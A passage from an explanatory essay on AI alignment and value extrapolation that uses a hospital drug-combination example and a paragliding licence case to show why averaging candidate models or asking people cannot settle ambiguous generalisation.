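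Armstrong agreed that cautious combination does not work for directly opposed goals. He would ignore sudden reversals unless a person's behaviour hints at one, just as people ignore "grue". He also argued that strange extensions tend to cancel out, because for each one that reverses a wish, another doubles it. When Filan asked why the average of a wish and its opposite would not be zero, Armstrong appealed to simplicity and to the fact that people say they don't want their values to reverse for no reason. These grounds are sensible, but they are an inductive bias based on knowledge of people, and it could not be learned from the past behaviour alone.

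The hospital cannot combine its relations this way. For a standard dose of both drugs, the average of the predictions from A, B and C is 11.7 mmHg, which none of them predicts. If C is true, the average is wrong by 11.7 mmHg. Averaging can be a reasonable way to choose between actions, but it doesn't make the relations agree.

### Asking a person

A single answer was enough in the coin game because a person could see at once which image showed success. Whether asking works depends on why the label is missing. If labels are only expensive, the hospital can collect one for an input on which the candidates disagree, as in the tests with volunteers. A pharmacologist's opinion is a cheaper substitute, but possibly nobody will know whether the second drug blocks the first until a patient has taken both.

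If people cannot judge the case, their answer can favour the wrong candidate. Someone who has never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would examine the mirrored dog and call it healthy. A better question is "Will it be able to eat ordinary food?", but only someone who already suspects the problem would think to ask it. Armstrong describes asking people as a stopgap for current systems and expects it will ultimately fail.

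If the concept is unsettled, someone has to decide how it applies to the new case. The researchers who made the repetition argument give the example of a paragliding event that separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. If every earlier pilot had both a licence and experience or had neither, further study of those pilots could not show how to classify the visitor, because the two features had never appeared separately, like the drugs in the combination tablet. The organisers had to choose, and a sensible choice depends on whether the rule is meant to satisfy the law or to prevent accidents.

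People cannot make such a decision for every new case, so a system also has to generalise from the decisions they do make. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies how many separate requirements a learner must see before it can also satisfy related ones it has not seen. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the seen and unseen requirements are connected, and somebody still has to specify meaningful requirements. The organisers' ruling on one foreign pilot could guide the next case if they gave a reason for it. Without a reason, "admit this pilot" fits both "admit anyone with enough experience" and "admit anyone with a foreign licence".
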